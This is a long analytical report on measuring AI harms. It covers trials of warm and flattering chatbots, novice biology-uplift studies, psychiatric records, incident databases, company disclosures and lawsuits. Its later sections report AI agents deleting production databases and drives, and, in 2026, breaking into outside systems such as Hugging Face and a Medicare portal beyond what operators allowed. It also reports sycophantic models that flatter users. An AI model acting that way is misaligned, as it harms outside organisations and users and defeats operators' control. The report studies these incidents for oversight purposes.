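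At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Over the month, the warm versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics.

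Kirk and colleagues also counted the participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimated one extra such person for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. Epidemiologists call this figure the *number needed to harm*. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk, so 23 corresponds to a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. "Harm" is a strong word for a pattern in questionnaire answers. The statistical evidence is also thin, because they tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Testing for a change in either direction would have given about 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

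A second group of 1,506 people had one conversation with the AI and then none for a month, which makes them nearly a comparison group of non-users. They did about as well emotionally as people who had discussed their feelings with the AI for four weeks. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of warm and cold versions.

Trials that give the comparison group a proper alternative activity are rarer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one by Guingrich and Graziano, who had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. They found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion. But with roughly 90 people in each group, the trial would probably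 have missed any effect much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and the effects Kirk and colleagues found were all far smaller than that.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, tested Flourish, an app built to improve well-being. Students in both groups became less lonely over the semester, but loneliness fell faster among those with the app. Without the comparison group, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of the app. The result is encouraging for Flourish but is weak evidence about general chatbots, which developers build for other purposes. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) found relatively little research on general chatbots that estimates the effect of using one compared with not using one.

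### Flattering answers and judgement

Developers can directly control how readily a model agrees with people, so experiments on flattery test a choice developers make. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with some 1,600 people in total. Participants considered a conflict with another person and received advice from an AI that either took their side or did not. In the first experiment, the flattering answers raised people's rating of how right they had been by 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.4 points. The standard errors were below 0.2, so chance is very unlikely to explain these effects. In the second, people discussed conflicts from their own lives with a live model, and the effects were smaller, at about 1.0 and 0.5 points.

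People also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. But the experiments measured only intentions just after a conversation, and someone who feels entirely in the right at that point may still apologise the next morning.

### Whether models help novices in the laboratory

Trials can also test whether a model gives people an ability that they could misuse. Researchers call the gain from access to a model *uplift*. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether such a model would help a beginner with laboratory work.

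*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, run in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Everyone attempted the same practical tasks without human guidance. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks.

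With only nine successes in total, the estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The researchers conclude only that the models did not substantially increase completion and may have given a modest benefit, which does not prove that the models were harmless.

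The gains look much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written, multiple-choice and programming problems in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that novices with a model in that study were 4.16 times as accurate as those without one. One explanation for the gap is *tacit knowledge*, the manual and visual skills that people acquire only by practice.

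In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the trial using its chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). One task began with choosing materials, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate was 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, about twice what the original count implied. The models had often given wrong advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A trial of mid-2025 models is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help a novice.

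Developers have begun to use smaller trials in release decisions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared novices using its model Beam with novices using Kimi K3, a rival model, on a written planning exercise. The result was not statistically significant and the exercise involved no laboratory work, but Reflection used the result as one input in judging how much risk Beam would add. The comparison makes sense for that purpose because people who can't get Beam could use Kimi K3. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release can look nearly harmless while the help available to novices grows every year.

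Even a large uplift would be several steps away from an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is informed opinion that no trial could check.

### No cases among 1,000 people

Suppose that a trial of 1,000 chatbot users produces no case of some severe harm. If the true risk to each person is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, so by the usual 95 per cent standard the trial cannot rule out any risk below that. The shortcut is the *rule of three*:

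highest plausible risk ≈ 3 ÷ number of participants

Among a billion users, 0.3 per cent is three million people. This estimate holds only if the participants resemble the users, the harm appears before the trial ends, and the researchers would recognise it.

Averages don't help much in detecting rare harms either. If one participant in 1,000 had a breakdown that worsened their score by three standard deviations, the group's average would move by only 0.003 standard deviations, well within the interval of ±0.05 that Kirk and colleagues reported.

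Finding a case also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because some people fall ill anyway. Suppose a severe illness strikes 1 person in 10,000 during the trial without the chatbot and 2 in 10,000 with it. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that doubling. A university is unlikely to recruit that many, but large AI companies run A/B tests on enormous numbers of users. Those tests don't record who falls ill, so a company would have to ask people about their health afterwards or get their consent to consult medical records.

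### What psychiatric records show

Clinics see the severe cases that small trials miss. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the psychiatric records of one Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of them. The region's services saw 53,974 patients between September 2022 and June 2025, and the notes on 126 of them contained one of these terms. Two researchers read those notes and judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to talk through their problems.

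Dividing 38 by 53,974 does not give a reliable measure of risk, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots and the search could find only use that someone happened to mention and staff wrote down. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, warns that some patients who admit to using one still don't disclose what they told it. The number of worrying entries rose over time, but NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* quotes Østergaard attributing part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. Østergaard also expects that many more cases have gone undetected.

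The Danish researchers state that their notes are not evidence of a causal effect. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard goes further and argues that we "now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. This is reasonable advice to doctors, since a warning has little downside and chatbots do tend to agree with people, but it relies more on that tendency than on the 38 cases. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, omits the caveats and says that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening conditions and suicides.

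Case reports give more detail about how a chatbot might contribute to psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. They suggest that colleagues routinely ask patients which models they use, how often and for what. If enough clinics did so, researchers could compare the weeks before a patient's relapse with quieter weeks in the same patient's life. Lasting differences between patients, such as a family history of psychosis, could not then explain the results. The comparison would not show whether the chatbot use or the mania came first, because a person who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend the night talking to a chatbot.

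For now, the wider literature has the same weakness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and reports that problematic use correlates with symptoms of mental illness.

### What people say about their own use

Surveys are better at measuring how many people are exposed to a possible harm than how many suffer it. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their 2,028 participants before the trial began and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year. 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most of these people used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and few used companion apps. A developer that looks for emotional reliance only in companion apps would therefore miss most of the people exposed to it.

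The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reported that 31 per cent of people who use AI at least weekly turned to these tools for personal and emotional support. This is close to the previous figure, but that one is a share of all the adults surveyed. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German clinic, cites estimates from roughly 25 to 50 per cent for mental health use, which also mix surveys of the public with surveys of chatbot users.

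*Selection* is a problem whenever the people who answer differ from those who don't. The sample in the British trial matched the census, but everyone in it had agreed to spend a month talking to an AI, which people who dislike AI are less likely to do. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to complete a questionnaire.

Surveys also depend on what people remember and notice. Few people can say accurately how often they asked a chatbot for comfort last spring, and they can't report a harm they didn't notice. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people generally considered chatbots helpful and that negative experiences were uncommon, but it cautions that feeling helped is not the same as getting better. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift into delusions or crisis over days or weeks, which a single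 measurement can easily miss.

*Reverse causation* means that the supposed effect is really the cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. But loneliness is also an obvious reason to get an AI companion. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which change came first, but not whether something else, such as moving to a new city, caused both.

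Service outages partly avoid this problem, because users don't choose when they happen. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found spikes of negative posts in an online community for the companion app Character.AI when the service went down, and some people described symptoms of withdrawal. The outages very probably caused the distress. But the posts come from people attached enough to join a forum about the app, so they don't show how common the reaction is among all users.

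### Japan's surge in data breaches

National statistics cover enough people to measure rare events, but they have no comparison group and usually don't record whether AI was involved. Japan's recent figures on data breaches are a good test of how much such statistics can show. The table gives the counts and the daily rates they imply. The counts come from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent leaks through unauthorised access by Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission.

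| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October (first 16 days) | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the rate in spring. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, says that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI tools, which are good at finding weaknesses in software. That is plausible, but the regulator's table sorts reports only by month and by the number of people affected, so it does not show which attacks used AI.

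The table does not count attacks, either. When a company hires a contractor to handle personal data, both may report the same breach. Duplication alone could explain the October increase only if the average attack produced about nine times as many reports as in spring. This is conceivable, because one attack can affect many companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on a service called KARTE that affected about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. The same article cites a private survey in which breaches at such shared services rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November, out of 237 breaches in all.

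The table also groups reports by the month in which the regulator received them. A company that discovered in October that hackers had been in its systems since July would count towards October. News of other breaches may have prompted more companies to check their systems. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, which makes them too low.

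To attribute the rise to AI, investigators would need to examine a sample of breaches from October and another from spring, and find out which tools the attackers used. If they found AI in 70 per cent of the October attacks and 10 per cent of the earlier ones, that would be strong evidence that AI was involved in the rise. But some of those attackers might have broken in without AI, only more slowly, and a developer still wouldn't know whether they had used its model or a rival's. The Japanese figures give developers a good reason to search their own records for attacks on Japanese companies, but developers can't use them to work out how many breaches AI caused.

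### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The evidence from trials and developers' records agrees most closely on the danger of relying on what users like. Warm models lost much of their advantage within a month. People trusted flattering models more, but became less willing to mend a quarrel after using them. Anthropic's users approved of conversations that had apparently misled them. These studies used different models, people and methods, so a flaw in one study would not explain the pattern.

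Estimates of emotional dependence differ widely. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to it, whereas 23 per cent of participants in the British trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. Most of this difference must come from the definitions, since OpenAI looked for signs in what people typed, while Kirk and colleagues looked for modest changes in what people said they felt. The British figure is probably far too high as an estimate of clinical dependence, and OpenAI's would leave out anyone who is attached to ChatGPT but never mentions it.

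The findings on companionship also conflict. Observational research links heavy or sustained use to loneliness and lower well-being, while the trials found little or no average effect. The trials deserve more weight for the first few weeks of use, because they address selection and reverse causation directly. But the observational studies, though weak, are better evidence about somebody who has talked to the same companion every night for two years, because the trials don't cover such long use.

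## Incident databases, user complaints and lawsuits

A trial of a thousand people will probably miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000. Journalists, relatives and lawyers can find it because they start with someone who has already been hurt. Their reports often name the product and can describe a kind of harm that no developer thought to measure. But these cases are not a representative sample of AI users, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common a harm is.

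### Two databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation. Contributors send in links, mostly to news articles but sometimes to court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Editors decide whether each one describes a distinct event in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and they file all reports of the same event under one number. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. The record therefore depends heavily on what this small group happens to read. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

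The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and almost entirely automatic monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Around 1,000 of these events a day relate to AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary and compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to check for duplicates.

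On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in the spring. The monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database, partly because a *hazard* is anything that could plausibly lead to harm, which is far broader than a near miss. Of the first nine entries dated 2 December, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings from public figures or agencies, including Elon Musk's statement that AI might wipe out humanity.

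The label "incident" doesn't mean anyone has established harm either. When New Mexico sued Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images of children made with its chatbot Grok, the monitor's model wrote that "ignored warnings demonstrate a failure", although the warnings were only alleged in the new lawsuit. The AI Incident Database also accepts allegations, but its titles usually include "allegedly" or "reportedly".

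Both databases sort their cases by type. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes two of the schemes that the database's editors use. One records the kind of harm and whether it has happened or only might happen. In 2024 it covered only 214 incidents. The other records the system's goal, its method and the likely technical cause of the failure. This would be more useful to an engineer, but news stories seldom contain enough detail to fill it in. Language models can sort incidents faster, but according to the AI Incident Database, its own tool still misclassifies some of them.

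### Why the count can rise

The number of cases in a database depends on three things:

recorded cases = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a case is recorded

The number of cases in an incident database depends partly on the share of harms that get recorded, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as the result of a series of filters. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of all cases passed each of these six filters, one in 64 would end up in the database. If press coverage then led everyone to check whether AI was involved, so that every case passed the second filter, the count would double even if the number of harms stayed the same.

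These filters favour sudden, dramatic events with an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American teenager has a good chance of being included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English might never appear, even if it hurts more people.

Editors can also raise the count by searching one place more closely. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 in the following three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake election videos there had prompted a search back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

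TIME found that reports of people using AI maliciously had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI discrimination fell in 2025. The rise is probably at least partly real, because convincing fake videos have become much easier to make. The drop is weak evidence that discrimination fell, since rejected applicants rarely learn that AI was involved and reporters may have moved on to newer stories. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sensibly presents its results as changes in media coverage.

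The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That is not very reassuring, because coverage of product launches and stock market scares lowers the share without reducing harm. Judging the risk to users requires comparing incidents with the number of users or how much they use AI.

### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to do this with public data. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count as harm and over what period. The next step is to estimate both exposure and harm in two periods and grade the quality of the evidence. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The result goes into one of four categories:

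- *Escalating*: harm per exposure is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
- *Mitigating*: exposure is rising, but harm per exposure is not.
- *Concentrating*: exposure is falling, but harm per exposure is not.
- *Receding*: harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.

Cases that the evidence cannot separate are unclassifiable.

The paper's main example is how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. The OECD monitor contained 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or general articles, and together they covered only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, had only 12 matching entries for 2025, but two of them described large numbers of users or chatbot personas, which pushed the estimated number of harms above 10,000.

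So the team built an estimate from other sources. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of every chatbot's weekly users have such a conversation, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. They also assumed that 60 per cent of replies were unacceptable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that.

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
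| Conversations with an unacceptable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an unacceptable reply | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of bad replies rose by two thirds while each conversation became safer. The framework's term for this is "mitigating". When the team allowed for uncertainty, that category had a weight of 59 per cent, "unclassifiable" 32 per cent and "escalating" 10 per cent.

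The result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The exposure estimate assumes a constant 0.15 per cent, so it changes only with the number of users. The fall in bad replies comes from OpenAI's scores on deliberately difficult conversations, not ordinary traffic, and the team applied those scores to rivals that had published nothing comparable. The "mitigating" label therefore mostly restates OpenAI's account of its own progress, and the 4 million can't be treated as a count of harmful replies. Still, the method's assumptions are easy to see, unlike those behind a chart of rising incidents. The team also reports that it could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try.

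### Incidents and legal duties

Researchers can also use a database to check whether companies did what regulators expect once a product is in use. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, other deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the reports for words associated with nine duties or recommendations in the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary US framework. The word "recall", for instance, counted as evidence that the company had withdrawn a system.

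Of the 480 incidents, 77.1 per cent showed no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires, but 57.5 per cent involved some form of recall, suspension or removal. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 456 of the incidents (95 per cent). Of the incidents that a company discovered itself, 87.5 per cent counted as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others.

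These numbers are much weaker evidence about compliance than they seem. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so it could not have bound anyone in 2020. News stories rarely mention whether a company had a monitoring programme, and Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from a legal finding. The method also created part of the gap between 87.5 and 5.3 per cent. The software treated how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so a company that found its own fault was likely to pass.

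The 95 per cent figure suggests that when a harm becomes public, the developer is seldom the one who revealed it. It doesn't measure how often developers find faults themselves. If a company finds a fault and quietly fixes it, journalists have nothing to report, so the database will contain few such cases however common they are.

### What companies tell their investors

US-listed companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and notify it of certain important events. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, though much of the language was generic.

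Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether companies tell investors about AI incidents that have already happened. They took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's filings over the next 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

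| Most specific disclosure within a year | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general risk involving similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The third row is weaker than it looks. Only 84 of the 278 cases had a filing that mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved. A company could qualify by warning about misinformation in general after its chatbot had defamed someone.

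The incidents that companies disclosed to investors mostly had visible financial or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi business, Cruise. The study found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose severe harms, but it had only seven substantive disclosures and would probably have missed even a threefold difference.

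The main result is robust. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that seemed undisclosed and found no disclosures they had missed. When they varied the time window and excluded the companies with the most incidents, the share without a substantive disclosure stayed between 92.5 and 99 per cent. One General Motors case moved from the second row to the first after a later check, bringing the number of specific disclosures to five.

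These findings don't mean that the companies broke the law. They generally have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. An injury to one user may be financially trivial for Alphabet or Meta, which account for more than half of the 307 incidents, so investors may not learn about it from the companies' filings. The study didn't search earnings calls or press releases, and it excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic were for most of the period.

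### Asking users and testers directly

All these studies depend on journalists hearing about a case. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people who use a particular system can report bad experiences directly to an organisation that collects the reports in a standard form and looks for patterns. Because the reports all concern one system, the organisation can compare them with the number and kinds of people who use the system.

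Suppose that people over 70 make up 5 per cent of a chatbot's users but send 20 per cent of the reports about wrong doses of medicine, which is four times the average rate. If they are at most twice as likely as the average user to report the same mistake, they must encounter it at least twice as often. Developers can reason this way even if many users never report mistakes, as long as they have some idea of who tends to complain.

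Analysts who check the reports every day will eventually see a worrying pattern by chance. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai, Gradu and colleagues address this with a *sequential test*, which sets a stricter standard to allow for repeated checks. They tried it on records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, and it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed them.

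A system for collecting user complaints could catch faults that users never complain about in public. It would miss harms that users can't see, and an organized campaign could flood it with false reports. A company that collects complaints about its own product may also prefer not to publish how many it receives.

A *flaw report* describes a weakness that other people can reproduce, whether or not it has hurt anyone. In 2023, for example, researchers found that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for such reports, published rules for outside testers, and legal protection for testers who follow them. It also proposes a way for companies to share reports, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

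Flaw reports avoid some of the problems with news stories. An engineer can run the reported prompt a thousand times, measure how often the model fails, install a fix and run the prompt again. Comparing the results shows how the fix changes the model's behaviour, but not how many real users typed the prompt or what happened to them.

Some companies share details of an attack only in confidence. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, where companies can confidentially report tampering with their models, voice cloning and other malicious acts. Confidentiality probably leads companies to report cases they would otherwise keep hidden, but it also prevents the public from seeing those cases and researchers who might want to count them from doing so.

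### What lawsuits bring out

A lawsuit can produce records that no incident database has. A family that sues may already have the full transcript of the user's conversations on a phone or laptop. During *discovery*, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a court can order the company to produce internal emails, test results and logs. However, the complaint that begins the case is one side's account, written to win the case.

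Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They quote these at length in their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

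In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had violated its terms by bypassing its safeguards. The two accounts of the transcript are compatible, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and also help the same person plan a suicide.

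If the allegation about the 377 flags is true, OpenAI was able to detect the danger but did not respond to it adequately. The number of users who had as many flags and did not die would help show how well the flags predict death, but a single family's transcript doesn't contain that number.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. This is strong evidence of a mechanism for harm, because the company had little reason to invent it, but it doesn't show that the weakness caused this death. Other developers can test their own models for the same weakness.

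Most of the evidence about what would have happened without the chatbot is in the rest of a person's life. Friends, teachers and doctors may well know things that aren't in the transcript. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked Raine's family for a list of people who attended his memorial service, a request the family's lawyers called harassment. OpenAI presumably wanted to find people who knew how he had been doing.

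The lawsuits against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, have established less than their publicity suggests. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an intense attachment to one of its characters. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims, and Google said it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, finding the claims legally sufficient if true without deciding whether they were true.

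Mengesha and colleagues cite a January 2026 CNN report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health and suicides. A trial might have tested the claims in those suits, whereas a settlement ends discovery and usually leaves causation undecided, though it can spare a family years in court. Character.AI had already announced in late 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, but a company can act on a risk it considers serious without admitting that it caused a death.

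Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

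If the central claim in these suits is that OpenAI misled the public, the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The most important documents would then show what the company knew about the risks when it described the product as safe. They could also reveal the detection lag, because they would show when the company was first warned.

In November 2025, a US magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case and that the order threatened its users' privacy. The publishers wanted to look for copies of their articles, but a random sample of that size could also show how often a model mishandles conversations about suicide. Transcripts from only the people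 who sued can't show this. A court in an injury case would have to decide whether this information was worth exposing the conversations of millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit.

### What a single case can prove

How much one case can prove depends largely on how directly the AI's action led to the harm. In Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026, several incidents involve AI agents that reportedly deleted data: one running on Anthropic's Claude Code wiped a company's production database, another from Google emptied a user's entire D: drive, and an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a different company's database. If the logs confirm these reports, it is fairly easy to tell that the agent caused the loss, because the data would not have been deleted then without its command. It is harder to tell whether an AI's actions caused a suicide, because a suicide has far more possible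 causes.

Similar reports about different companies' products suggest a general type of failure, not just a bug in one program. Developers can guard against that type of failure without knowing how common it is, for instance by making agents ask before deleting anything. One well-documented case is also enough to refute a claim that a safeguard always works.

A near miss can be just as informative about how harm occurs. The same roundup includes a hospital alert, reportedly generated by AI, that prompted staff to give a dialysis patient intravenous fluids that might have been inappropriate, but a clinician stepped in. The case shows that the alert may be dangerous for dialysis patients and that a human check worked once.

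Three cases of deleted drives or databases don't show how often such deletions happen, because they could come from a thousand sessions or a billion. Anthropic, Google and Cursor would have to search their own logs to work out the rate.

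## Investigations of AI agents that acted on outside systems in 2026

In 2026 developers learned that their agents had broken into, or tried to break into, organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. These were *control incidents*, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set, without direction from the operator or an attacker. A customer whose database is deleted by a coding agent notices and knows whom to blame, but an outside organisation may see an intrusion without knowing who is behind it. The developer may have a full record of what its agent did but no reason to look at it among billions of other records.

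### Who noticed, and when

The dates for the first two cases in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack and from documents tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Dashes mark steps without a date.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | First signal inside the developer | Who recognised it | Affected party told | Public told |
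|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Late May, then an alert on 27 June | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | On record by 12 August | OpenAI's security team | 10 September | 24 September by the Australian government |
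| Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project in a UK government test | July | — | — | — | By 26 August |
| Agents calling themselves OpenAI's posted on a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | — | Outside researchers | — | 4 September by the researchers |
| Agents tried to hack three public data providers | 25 May–21 June | — | Outside researchers | — | 23 September by the researchers |

The table leaves out the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered, as well as the 20 visa applications and the false tip to Philadelphia police, which also involved Anthropic. It also omits an event with Google's Gemini in an outside laboratory's test and the agents from Trajectory Labs that probed the website of the research group Epoch AI.

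Detection took about nine days in the Hugging Face case, counting from 11 July, when agents first ran their own commands on the company's servers. It took up to 54 days in the Medicare case. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but after learning of the Medicare case it took at least 29 days to write to the Australian agency.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

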